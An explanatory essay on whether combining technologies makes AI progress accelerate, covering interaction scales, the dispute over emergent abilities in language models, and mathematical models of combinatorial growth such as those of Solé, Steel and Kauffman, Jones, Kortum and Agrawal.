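# Recombination of technologies and non-linear acceleration in AI

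## What it means for a combination to give more than its parts

New technologies consist largely of older ones. A smartphone joins a radio, a camera, a computer and a battery, all of which existed before it. Recombination means making a new technology by joining existing ones in a new way. Some forecasters predict that progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), will come ever faster, because joined technologies produce gains that no part would give alone and every new technology adds to the stock of things to join. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025), a current example of this reasoning, presents eight fields, among them AI, robotics, quantum technology and engineering biology, as jointly creating value that no single innovation could. It describes a progression from "combination" through "convergence" to "compounding", the stage at which the Forum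 expects "exponential" effects. The World Economic Forum (2026) later wrote of capabilities that "feel like step changes, not increments".

The prediction bundles three claims:

- The interaction claim: a combination achieves more than the separate effects of its parts would lead one to expect.
- The invention claim: the more components inventors have to hand, the faster they invent.
- The acceleration claim: AI progress will therefore speed up.

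Combinations can beat their parts without speeding up invention, and invention can speed up without accelerating AI. Suppose that every pair of components in a workshop beats its parts. Ten components make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, but if the staff can test only ten pairs a year, doubling the components does not speed up invention. With more staff, inventions would come faster, but AI may still advance at its old pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, or because progress is held up by a bottleneck, a step that the new inventions do not speed up, such as building chip factories. AI could also accelerate without any interaction between technologies, simply because companies spend more on it.

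The view of invention as recombination is more than a century old. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter traced economic change to "new combinations", which included new goods, production methods, markets, sources of supply and ways of organizing an industry. The economist W. Brian Arthur narrowed the idea to technology in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that every technology consists of components that are themselves technologies, and that each finished technology can become a component of later ones. The invention claim builds on that last step, which the equations of combinatorial growth make precise. (The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg first used the term "technological convergence" for industries that shared the same machining techniques. It now also covers fields that merge into joint systems.) Schumpeter and Arthur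 explain where new things come from, but not how much a particular combination adds over its parts, which first has to be defined.

### Interaction and its scale

Whether a combination gives more than its parts depends on whether the separate gains are added or multiplied. Suppose a system solves 20% of a set of problems on its own, 30% with component A, 35% with component B, and 50% with both. A alone adds 10 percentage points and B alone adds 15, so adding the gains would give 45%, which the combination exceeds. But A alone also multiplies the success rate by 1.5 and B alone by 1.75, and multiplying those factors would give 52.5%. By that measure the joint gain is sub-multiplicative, meaning smaller than the product of the separate gains.

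An interaction is the difference between what a combination achieves and what its components' separate effects predict, on a stated scale. When the difference is positive, the combination has an emergent gain. The term also covers an ability of the whole that no component has alone. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formulas for medical trials that test two treatments at once. The success rate is p₀₀ with neither component, p₁₀ with A alone, p₀₁ with B alone, and p₁₁ with both. The additive interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, here +0.05, where zero means no interaction. The multiplicative interaction is p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁), here 0.95, where one means no interaction. A third version applies the multiplicative rule to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Pharmacologists often prefer a fourth, Bliss independence, under which each component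 removes the same share of failures whether or not the other is present.

| Rule for predicting the combination | Prediction | Observed 50% is |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gains | 45% | higher |
| Multiply the success rates | 52.5% | lower |
| Multiply the odds | 48% | higher |
| Remove failures independently | 43% | higher |

None of the four reference models is correct in general. Drug researchers argued over their own models for much of the twentieth century. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) recounts how a 1992 conference at Saariselkä, Finland, agreed, at least on paper, that anyone who claims synergy should name the model behind the claim. Naming the model matters because the additive and multiplicative predictions differ by the product of the two separate gains divided by the base rate, which in the example is 0.10 × 0.15 / 0.20, or 7.5 points. That gap is zero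 only if one of the components does nothing. Two components that both work must therefore show an interaction on at least one of the two scales, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out for medical studies, so a report of "synergy" tells the reader almost nothing unless it names the scale.

Some interactions remain on any scale. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, stretching or compressing the scale can remove an interaction as long as the lines on its graph do not cross. If they cross, a component helps in one setting and harms in another, and no rescaling can turn the harm into help. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites such a case. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, lowered the scores of language models with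 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) or fewer and raised the scores of models with about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so the crossing point is not the same for all models. Within the first family of models, though, the effect changed sign, so rescaling the scores could not remove the interaction.

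A combination can also pass a test for synergy and still do worse than the same total amount of one part. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes two hypothetical drugs with identical dose curves, each producing 25% of the full effect at a dose of 4 and 91% at a dose of 8. When a dose of 4 of each is combined, the additive rule counts any effect above 50% as synergy, and Bliss independence counts any effect above about 43%. A mixture that reached 60% would pass both tests but would be less effective than a dose of 8 of either drug alone. Joining two AI models likewise takes more computation than running one, so the more relevant comparison may be with a single model given the same total computation.

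### Thresholds that look like interactions

Suppose a task has five steps that must all go right. If each step works 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If each step works 90% of the time, the task succeeds 59% of the time. Each step is then 1.5 times as reliable, but the task's success rate is more than seven times as high. This happens even though no step helps another, because the scoring rule gives no credit for getting four steps out of five right.

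Such a rule can produce an interaction on the additive scale even when neither component affects the other's step. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 60% success rate, so the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. Component A raises the first step's success rate to 90%, which raises the whole task's to 54%. Component B does the same for the second step. Together they raise the task's success rate to 81%, nine points above the additive prediction of 72%. There is no interaction on the multiplicative scale, because each component multiplies the task's success rate by 1.5, and 36% × 1.5 × 1.5 = 81%.

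*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in image generators. The researchers trained models on pictures of plain shapes that varied in form, color and size, left out some combinations, and then asked the models to draw the missing ones. Their score for a picture was the product of three probabilities, one for each attribute. The models learned the attributes gradually, but the ability to draw an unseen combination seemed to appear suddenly, because a product stays low until its last factor has risen. The researchers caution against applying results from such simple pictures directly to large models. Such a threshold can matter a great deal in practice, since someone who asks for a small blue triangle has no use for a small red one, but it is not evidence that the parts strengthen each other.

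### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

The best-known dispute about sudden gains in AI was about this distinction. In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability of a language model as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic as training computation grew by several powers of ten, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites figures for three-digit addition: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

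Wei and colleagues noted that scoring long answers by exact match may make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. They found that the probability models assigned to correct answers was already rising while accuracy was still near chance. They thought the scoring method was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

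*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes sudden jumps in ability mainly to scoring that requires the whole answer to be right. It assumes that the chance p of getting a single token (a short chunk of text) right rises smoothly with a model's size. The chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is then roughly p to the power L, which stays near zero and then rises sharply. The addition figures fit this explanation fairly well. If an answer has three digits and the model gets each right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, an unremarkable climb given that the last model is thirteen times the size of the middle one.

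On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that counts only the top-ranked option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict rule but used far more test questions, the small models scored low but above chance. Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts, but that phrase overstates the result. The experiments compared larger models with smaller ones and didn't combine any components, so they address whether abilities appear suddenly at a certain model size, not whether recombination produces more than its parts.

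Critics answered that a lenient score can also hide large errors. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Du and colleagues, with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, in which jumps in performance persisted under continuous scores.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a role for chance that neither camp had proposed. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for their random starting values, and tested them on additions longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, which is hard to reconcile with the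 view that leaps in ability are purely a mirage created by the metric. The share of runs that succeeded changed smoothly with size. Developers usually train one model per size, so whether their curve shows a leap or a gentle slope may depend on luck.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to see when the models became able to continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared abruptly and at unpredictable moments, on average earlier in the larger models. It coincided with changes in attention heads, the parts of a network that select which earlier text to draw on. One head learned to attend to the preceding token and another learned to copy. When the researchers transplanted the learned attention patterns into a version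 of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is a small but properly emergent gain, because the task needed both heads and neither could do it alone.

So neither position holds in its simple form. Strict scoring produced many of the reported leaps, but some abilities do appear abruptly within a single training run. Across large populations of models, change again looks gradual. Berti and colleagues describe Sun and Wang's analysis of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Recent textbooks focus on how to assess claims of emergence rather than on whether emergence is real. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) separates scoring thresholds from changes in what a model computes, and recommends comparing models across sizes and random initializations to tell them apart. *From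 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) rates a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds under changes of metric, test subset and prompt, and if there is a mechanism behind it.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The acceleration claim concerns change over time, and its vocabulary causes as much confusion as "emergent" did. Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount each year, and exponential when it rises by the same percentage each year, which gives a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before: for example, 8 years, then 4, 2, 1 and so on. A quantity that starts at 1 and follows this pattern equals 16 / (16 − t) after t years. The doubling times never add up to more than 16 years, however many there are, so the formula goes to infinity as t approaches 16.

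| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 14 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 16 | 3 | 4 | infinite |

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, take hyperbolic growth seriously in *From AGI to ASI* as a possible result of AI that speeds up AI research. They add that frictions in finite systems normally bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, and that nobody knows where those frictions would set in for automated research.

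Their figures for the present also show that combining improvements can produce fast growth that doesn't accelerate. They estimate that hardware improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold. Multiplied together, these make the effective computing power behind AI grow 11-fold a year (they round down to ten), far faster than any one factor. But the product of constant growth rates is also constant, so this growth is exactly exponential and its doubling time stays the same.

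The term "non-linear" is imprecise. It covers exponential growth, hyperbolic growth, S-curves and even growth that is slowing to a stop, since none of these is a straight line. Writers also apply it to positive interactions and thresholds, which do not describe change over time. "Acceleration", meaning a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale, is more useful. Exponential growth accelerates on an ordinary scale but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Only growth faster than exponential counts as acceleration there.

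Whether progress appears to slow or accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it, as a calculation by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) shows in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, the longest task it completes half the time has about ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Suppose the task length starts at one step and doubles every year. The accuracy this requires is 50%, then 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The yearly gains in accuracy shrink from 21 points to 4, so progress looks nearly exhausted even though task length is growing exponentially. Real models don't follow the formula exactly. In the researchers' tests, the best model, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step of a simple running sum, but within 15 turns it was completing fewer than half of the tasks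 without a mistake, in part because models that see their own earlier errors make more of them.

### Testing for interaction and for acceleration

Researchers usually measure a component's contribution with an ablation, which means removing the component and seeing how far performance falls. In the example with A and B, removing A from the full system lowers the score from 50% to 35%, and removing B lowers it to 30%. These losses of 15 and 20 points add up to 35, but the full system is only 30 points better than the base. The sum is too high because both losses include the additive interaction, so adding them counts it twice. Someone who ran only the ablations would not notice this, because they would not have tested the system with neither component.

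A factorial test tries every on-and-off combination of the components, four for two components, so the experimenter can compute the interaction on whichever scale suits the question. Five components require 32 versions of the system and ten require 1,024, whereas testing the full system and then removing each of ten components in turn requires only eleven. Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because the estimate combines the errors of all four success rates. With 100 separate test problems for each version, the five-point interaction in the example would have a standard error of about nine points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take about 1,350 problems per version, and the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that newly trained models need repeated training runs as well. This helps explain why developers skip factorial tests. Wei and colleagues mention 14 tasks on which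 Google's PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance while two much larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. Better training data and a different way of encoding numbers were among the suspected reasons, but nobody had isolated them, because ablating every difference would have required too much computation.

To test for acceleration, one plots the measure of progress against time on a logarithmic scale and checks whether a straight line fits the whole record or the later part is steeper. A long record helps, because the exponential and hyperbolic columns in the table above agree at both year 0 and year 8, so measurements from those two years alone could not distinguish them. A single jump followed by a return to the old slope is a one-time gain. A lasting increase in slope could come from faster growth in spending on computers rather than from recombination, so one also needs to plot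 the inputs alongside the results.

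## Mathematical models of growth by combination

Economists, physicists and biologists have modeled mathematically how inventions lead to more inventions. Some of their models predict that the number of inventions will become infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Others predict steady or slowing growth. The modelers mostly agree that inventions are combinations, but they make different assumptions about whether old inventions stay useful, whether anyone has time to test the new combinations, and how much the best new combination improves on the previous best.

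### Pairs of inventions

The simplest model counts pairs. N inventions make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to N²/2 when N is large. If a fixed share of all pairs yields something new each year, the number of new inventions per year is proportional to N²:

dN/dt = μN²

The constant μ stands for how often a pair succeeds. Dividing both sides by N shows that the percentage growth rate is μN, so it rises with the number of inventions, which is what makes growth hyperbolic. To solve the equation, one rewrites it as dN/N² = μ dt and integrates, which gives 1/N₀ − 1/N = μt, where N₀ is the number of inventions at the start. Hence

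N = N₀ / (1 − μN₀t)

which goes to infinity at t = 1/(μN₀). With one invention at the start and μ = 1/16, this is the formula 16 / (16 − t) from the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, with its singularity in year 16.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, compare this with a chemical reaction in which two molecules must meet. They also give a more general form, dN/dt = μN^(1+z). When z = 0, growth is exponential. When z = 1, every pair counts and the equation is the one above. For any z above zero there is still a singularity, at t = 1/(zμN₀^z), and each doubling takes 2^(−z) times as long as the one before. With z = 0.1, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and the singularity in the example moves from year 16 to year 160. Exponential growth and very weak hyperbolic growth therefore look almost the same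 for a long time, although only one of them has a singularity. (Solé and colleagues fitted the equation to recent US patent counts and got a singularity in 2027.)

The result depends on three assumptions: every pair has the same chance of success, no invention ever goes out of date, and the share of pairs that succeed stays constant however many pairs there are.

### The adjacent possible

Many inventions need more than two ingredients. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, with Kauffman among them, turned the idea into an equation for the number of goods M in an economy:

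M(t+1) = M(t) + α₁ × M(t) + α₂ × (number of pairs) + α₃ × (number of triples) + …

and so on up to the combination of all goods at once. The first α is for changes to a single good. The α's get smaller as the combinations get larger, because useful combinations of many goods are harder to find. Ten goods have 1,023 combinations of all sizes, counting single goods, and twenty have 1,048,575. Koppl and colleagues use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution: a single process, operating in the same way throughout, produces a very long period of slow change and then a sudden rise. *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022), named after the "theory of the adjacent possible", allows a fraction of the existing objects to disappear at each step.

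In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman point out that the equation of Koppl and colleagues is deterministic, allows fractional numbers of goods and never removes a good. In their own version, over any short interval, every combination of existing items has a small chance of producing one new item, and every item has a small chance of disappearing.

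Suppose that nothing disappears, only pairs can combine, and each pair produces a new item once a year on average. Two items make one pair, so the first new item takes a year. Three items make three pairs, so the next takes a third of a year, and the ones after that take a sixth, a tenth and so on. These infinitely many waits add up to exactly two years, so the number of items becomes infinite in that time, which is a singularity. If each item instead produced new ones on its own, once a year, the waits would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. Their sum has no limit, so growth would be exponential, with no singularity.

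In the main version of the model, a combination of i items produces something new at the rate Pαⁱ, so each extra ingredient lowers the chance by the same factor. With n items, new ones then appear at the total rate P((1 + α)ⁿ − 1). Steel and colleagues work through a case with 10 items at the start, α = 0.01 and P = 1. The expected time to the explosion is 241.7 periods. Their formulas also give the progress along the way:

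| Items | New items per period | Expected periods left until the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 241.7 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 46.7 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 14.9 |
| 500 | 144 | 0.7 |

Combination contributes almost nothing to growth in the long early phase. With 10 items, changes to single items produce 0.100 new items per period and all combinations together produce less than 0.005, so the stock at first grows exponentially, by about 1% per period. Pairs produce new items as fast as single items do only once the stock reaches about 200 items, when 94% of the expected time has passed. The model thus reproduces the slow start mainly by assuming that combinations are rare, to a degree set by α.

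Steel and colleagues report a standard deviation of 12.3 periods for the time to the explosion, but this does not agree with their own formula, which gives the variance as the sum of the squares of the expected waits. The expected waits for the first two new items, 9.6 and 8.6 periods, already give a standard deviation of 12.9, and the whole series gives about 27.8. Even so, chance changes the time to the explosion by only about a tenth, and most of that variation comes from the first few dozen items.

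There is little historical evidence for this model. Steel and colleagues cite about a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred in the time of Cro-Magnon people, thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and billions of kinds of goods today. Many curves would fit four figures this rough. The model can also place the explosion at any date, because changing the constant P rescales every waiting time (halving P doubles them all).

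### Loss of old items, and steps of time

Some technologies disappear. Carriages and harness shops, for example, declined after the car arrived. Steel and colleagues prove that with constant loss rates, the number of items always either explodes or falls to zero, and that the expected time until one of these happens is finite. The number cannot stay stable in the long run because losses grow in proportion to the number of items, while combinations grow much faster. In the worked case, if each item had a 2% chance of disappearing per period, gains and losses would balance at about 127 items. A stock well below that would probably die out, and one well above it would probably explode.

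Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) raise a different objection in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, arguing that the singularity results from treating time as continuous. If inventions arrive in yearly batches, the pairwise equation becomes N(t+1) = N(t) + μN(t)², which gives a finite number for every year. In the example with a singularity in year 16, the yearly version gives only about 8 for that year, but growth still accelerates, reaching 230 in year 20 and 786,000 in year 22. The model of Steel and colleagues counts whole items but still reaches infinity in finite time, because the wait for the next item can become arbitrarily short. A singularity is impossible if each invention takes some minimum time to make and to become available as an ingredient. In practice it surely does, but this still allows several years of extremely fast growth.

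Bellina and colleagues also warn against using such curves to predict dates. A 1960 article in *Science* fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed. The same method would have put the singularity 300 years ahead in Charlemagne's time and 30 years ahead in Napoleon's. The simple models don't include resource limits, so their singularity dates don't indicate when growth will slow.

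### Old inventions that fall out of use

Solé and colleagues found that some forms of obsolescence can prevent the explosion. In their extended model, an invention combines k earlier ones on average, and inventors are less likely to use older ones. They assume that the chance of using an invention is proportional to age^(−γ), where age is the number of inventions made since. With γ = 0.3, an invention ten times as old is half as likely to be used, and with γ = 0.6, it is a quarter as likely.

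Adding up these chances over all N existing inventions gives a usable stock proportional to N^(1−γ). Since each new invention draws k ingredients from that stock,

dN/dt is proportional to N^((1−γ)k)

This is the earlier general equation with (1 − γ)k in place of 1 + z. It has a singularity only if (1 − γ)k > 1, or equivalently k > 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.3 the threshold is 1.43, so inventions that combine pairs (k = 2) are enough to produce a singularity. For γ = 0.6 the threshold rises to 2.5, so it takes triples (k = 3).

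| Ageing (γ) | Inventions combined (k) | Exponent (1 − γ)k | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | hyperbolic |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.4 | hyperbolic |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | exponential |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | slower than exponential |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 | hyperbolic |

In the fourth row, doubling the number of inventions, N, raises the yearly output of new ones only 1.74-fold, so the percentage growth rate falls as N rises. N eventually grows like the fifth power of time and remains finite at any finite time, even though every invention in that row is a combination.

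Solé and colleagues then tried faster forgetting, in which the chance of using an invention falls exponentially with its age, as e^(−γ × age). The usable stock is now (1 − e^(−γN))/γ. While N is small, this is almost equal to N, and growth is close to hyperbolic. As N rises, the usable stock approaches a ceiling of 1/γ. With γ = 0.000002, a value from one of their illustrations, inventors never have more than the equivalent of 500,000 inventions to draw on, even if millions exist. The rest are in what Solé and colleagues call a "black hole" of forgotten designs. Once the usable stock is nearly constant, so is the number of new inventions each year, and growth becomes linear whatever the value of k.

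This result depends on measuring age in inventions instead of years. Every new invention then makes the old ones older, so obsolescence speeds up whenever invention does. If a fixed share δ of the usable stock S went out of date each year instead, pairwise combination would give dS/dt = μS² − δS. S would still reach infinity in finite time if it started above δ/μ, much as in the model of Steel and colleagues. Both kinds of ageing exist. A new phone displaces an older one because it is better, but engineers also retire at the same rate however fast their field moves. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites a finding by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed are still used in new patents, which suggests that technologies stay usable for a long time. However, a technology can remain in use even when inventors have forgotten most of the individual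 inventions based on it.

An explosion also requires the products of combination to become ingredients themselves. Bellina and colleagues model each patent as a combination of technological codes, the categories that describe what an invention uses. The number of possible patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, but in their equation new patents do not create new codes. If the number of codes grows by the same amount each year, the number of patents grows exponentially, without a singularity.

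Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, model the performance of technologies, which typically improves at a steady percentage rate, from 3% to 65% a year depending on the field. Inventors combine existing ideas about how to make something work, but here too continued progress needs outside input, in this case basic new ideas from the exchange between science and technology. Basnet and Magee attribute part of the difference between fields to how strongly the parts of a product depend on one another. Close ties between components can slow improvement, because changing one part of a highly interconnected machine disturbs others and engineers spend much of their effort on side effects such as waste heat.

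### How many combinations anyone can test

All of these models count inventions, so a trivial one counts as much as the steam engine. Economists usually care more about what the inventions are worth. The economist Paul Romer observed in 1993 that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set have more possible combinations than there are atoms in the universe. According to Jones, when Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have replied that the number may be huge, but "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!"

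Combinations have to be tested to find the useful ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares invention to an agricultural station crossing existing plant varieties to breed better ones. His main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn abundant potential ideas into usable form, rather than the ability to generate them. Once untested combinations are plentiful, as in the earlier workshop example, the number of inventions per year depends on the staff and money available for testing. If these stay constant, the stock of inventions grows linearly. If they grow in proportion to the economy, and the economy grows in proportion to the stock of inventions, growth is exponential. As Jones notes, the number of combinations then has almost no effect on the growth rate, because there are always more than enough of them.

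The explosive models avoid this limit by assuming that a fixed fraction of all combinations succeeds in each period. That requires the amount of testing to grow as fast as the number of combinations. In the worked example of Steel and colleagues, a stock of 500 items has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible combinations, and the equation gives each a nonzero chance of success in every period. This may be reasonable for molecules in a test tube, which collide on their own, but inventors have to choose which combinations to try.

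### The best of many draws

Jones studies how the best idea improves as people test more ideas. In his model, every combination of ingredients is a recipe whose productivity is drawn at random from a distribution, and people use only the best recipe found so far. After K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Similarly, if the climate did not change, the chance that today is the hottest day in K days of records would be 1/K. How much the record improves as K grows depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how rare exceptionally good recipes are.

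In a thin-tailed distribution, outstanding recipes are extremely rare. Take the exponential distribution, in which the chance that a recipe exceeds productivity x is e^(−θx). The best of K recipes lies roughly where this chance equals 1/K:

e^(−θZ) = 1/K, so Z = ln K / θ

With θ = 1, the best of a thousand recipes has a productivity of about 6.9, the best of a million about 13.8 and the best of a billion about 20.7. Each thousandfold increase in the number of recipes tested adds about 6.9. If the number of recipes grows at a constant percentage rate, productivity therefore grows linearly, and its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

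Combination makes up for this by multiplying the number of recipes. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are K = 2^N recipes. Then ln K = N × ln 2, so the best productivity is proportional to N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, but only doubles the best productivity. If N grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year, even though the number of recipes grows far faster than exponentially. For the bell curve, whose tail is thinner still, productivity grows at half the rate of N.

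An older model by the economist Samuel Kortum (1997) reaches exponential growth from the opposite direction, with fewer draws and a fatter tail. Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β), so a recipe twice as good is always rarer by the same factor. The best of K draws then grows like K^(1/β). With β = 3, a recipe twice as good is eight times as rare, and productivity grows by 1% a year if the number of draws grows by 3%. Putting Jones's 2^N recipes into Kortum's formula gives 2^(N/β), which rises faster than exponentially when N grows exponentially. The shape of the tail thus decides whether combination leads to acceleration:

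| Distribution of productivity | K grows exponentially | K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Has a maximum | levels off | levels off |
| Thin tail (exponential) | linear | exponential |
| Fat tail (Pareto) | exponential | faster than exponential |

Nobody can observe the distribution of ideas directly, but the two models predict different rates of valuable ideas. Each new draw has about a 1/K chance of setting a record, so the number of records per year is the number of new draws divided by K, which is the growth rate of K. In Kortum's model that rate is constant, so the flow of valuable ideas stays the same even as the number of researchers rises. In Jones's model the flow is proportional to the yearly increase in N, which grows exponentially. Jones finds that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, and takes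 this as support for the combinatorial model. These counts are an imperfect test because they also reflect what patent offices accept and what universities reward.

Jones's result has a demanding assumption of its own. N is the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have fully evaluated, and N grows because the number of researchers grows with the population. The hundredth ingredient alone adds 2⁹⁹ recipes, or about 6 × 10²⁹, and the model assumes that researchers learn the productivity of every one. If they could test only an exponentially growing number of recipes, thin-tailed draws would bring back linear growth. (AI that took over research might also break the link between N and the population.)

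Jones's model also makes the simplifying assumption that draws are independent, so a recipe's productivity is unrelated to that of its ingredients or of similar recipes, whereas real inventors mostly vary designs that already work. The model therefore provides no evidence about the interaction claim, that combinations perform better than their parts would predict. It concerns only the invention and acceleration claims, and shows that the number of possible combinations can explode without growth accelerating.

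### AI as a search tool

AI could change these results by helping researchers to find good combinations without testing them all. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, build this possibility into a standard model of economic growth. They write A for the world's stock of knowledge and assume that a single researcher has access to A^φ of it, with φ between 0 and 1. As knowledge accumulates, each person knows a shrinking share. The researcher can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations, most of them useless, and makes discoveries at the rate

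β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

The parameter θ measures how well researchers can exploit the growing number of combinations. When Z is large, a 1% increase in combinations yields about θ% more discoveries. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes β × ln Z, so discoveries rise only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, as in Jones's thin-tailed case. Agrawal and colleagues relate this to local search, in which an inventor starts from something that works and changes one ingredient at a time. The number of such changes is proportional to how much the inventor knows, however many combinations exist.

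AI tools that find relevant papers or laboratory materials raise φ, the researcher's access to knowledge. Tools that predict which combinations will work raise θ. Atomwise's program, for example, picks out promising drug molecules for further testing.

A small rise in θ can greatly increase the rate of discovery. Suppose A = 10,000 and φ = 0.5, so a researcher knows 100 ideas. With θ = 0, the rate of discovery is 69β. With θ = 0.1, it is 10,230β, about 150 times as high. If the researcher's knowledge then doubles to 200 ideas, the rate doubles when θ = 0 but rises about a thousandfold when θ = 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues show that if θ stays even slightly above zero, economic growth eventually accelerates without bound.

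Agrawal and colleagues rule out unlimited acceleration by assumption. In their main model, θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows, because they assume that the complexity of the search eventually overwhelms every discovery tool. Long-run growth then equals λn/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate and λ, between 0 and 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. AI that improves prediction speeds up growth for a time but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. AI that improves access to knowledge also raises the long-run rate. For example, with n = 1% and λ = 1, increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it from 2% to 2.5%. Agrawal and colleagues justify their assumption by saying that unlimited acceleration would break any reasonable growth model. That is a good reason to make the assumption in a usable economic model, but it isn't evidence about AI. In their closing remarks, they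 accept that AI could change the production of knowledge either modestly or dramatically.

Past growth may not be enough to tell which case holds. With θ = 0.001, φ = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate of knowledge falls until A reaches about five million, then rises. An economist with data only from before that point would see ideas getting harder to find and might conclude that θ was zero.

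The same parameter, θ, determines whether researchers produce more as a team than they would separately. A team of m researchers with no overlap in what they know can form 2^(mA^φ) combinations. If two such teams of equal size merge, they produce more than their previous combined output when θ is above zero, because members can now combine ideas across the old boundary, and the same amount when θ is zero. Overlapping knowledge lowers the merged team's output in either case.

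### Competition and the choice of combinations

Even if AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, companies may not pursue such combinations. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model companies that choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often, but they add more to knowledge when they succeed, and they open more opportunities for later research. A successful company has a monopoly until a rival's next innovation displaces it.

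AI carries out a share α of research tasks. In the simulations, more automation always makes distant combinations relatively easier, and full automation cuts the penalty for distance by two thirds compared with none. But AI also makes research cheaper and more productive for rivals, so more companies enter. Distant combinations especially attract them because they create more follow-up work, and the inventor may soon lose its monopoly. At some point this threat outweighs the technical advantage, and companies turn to safer combinations of closely related ideas.

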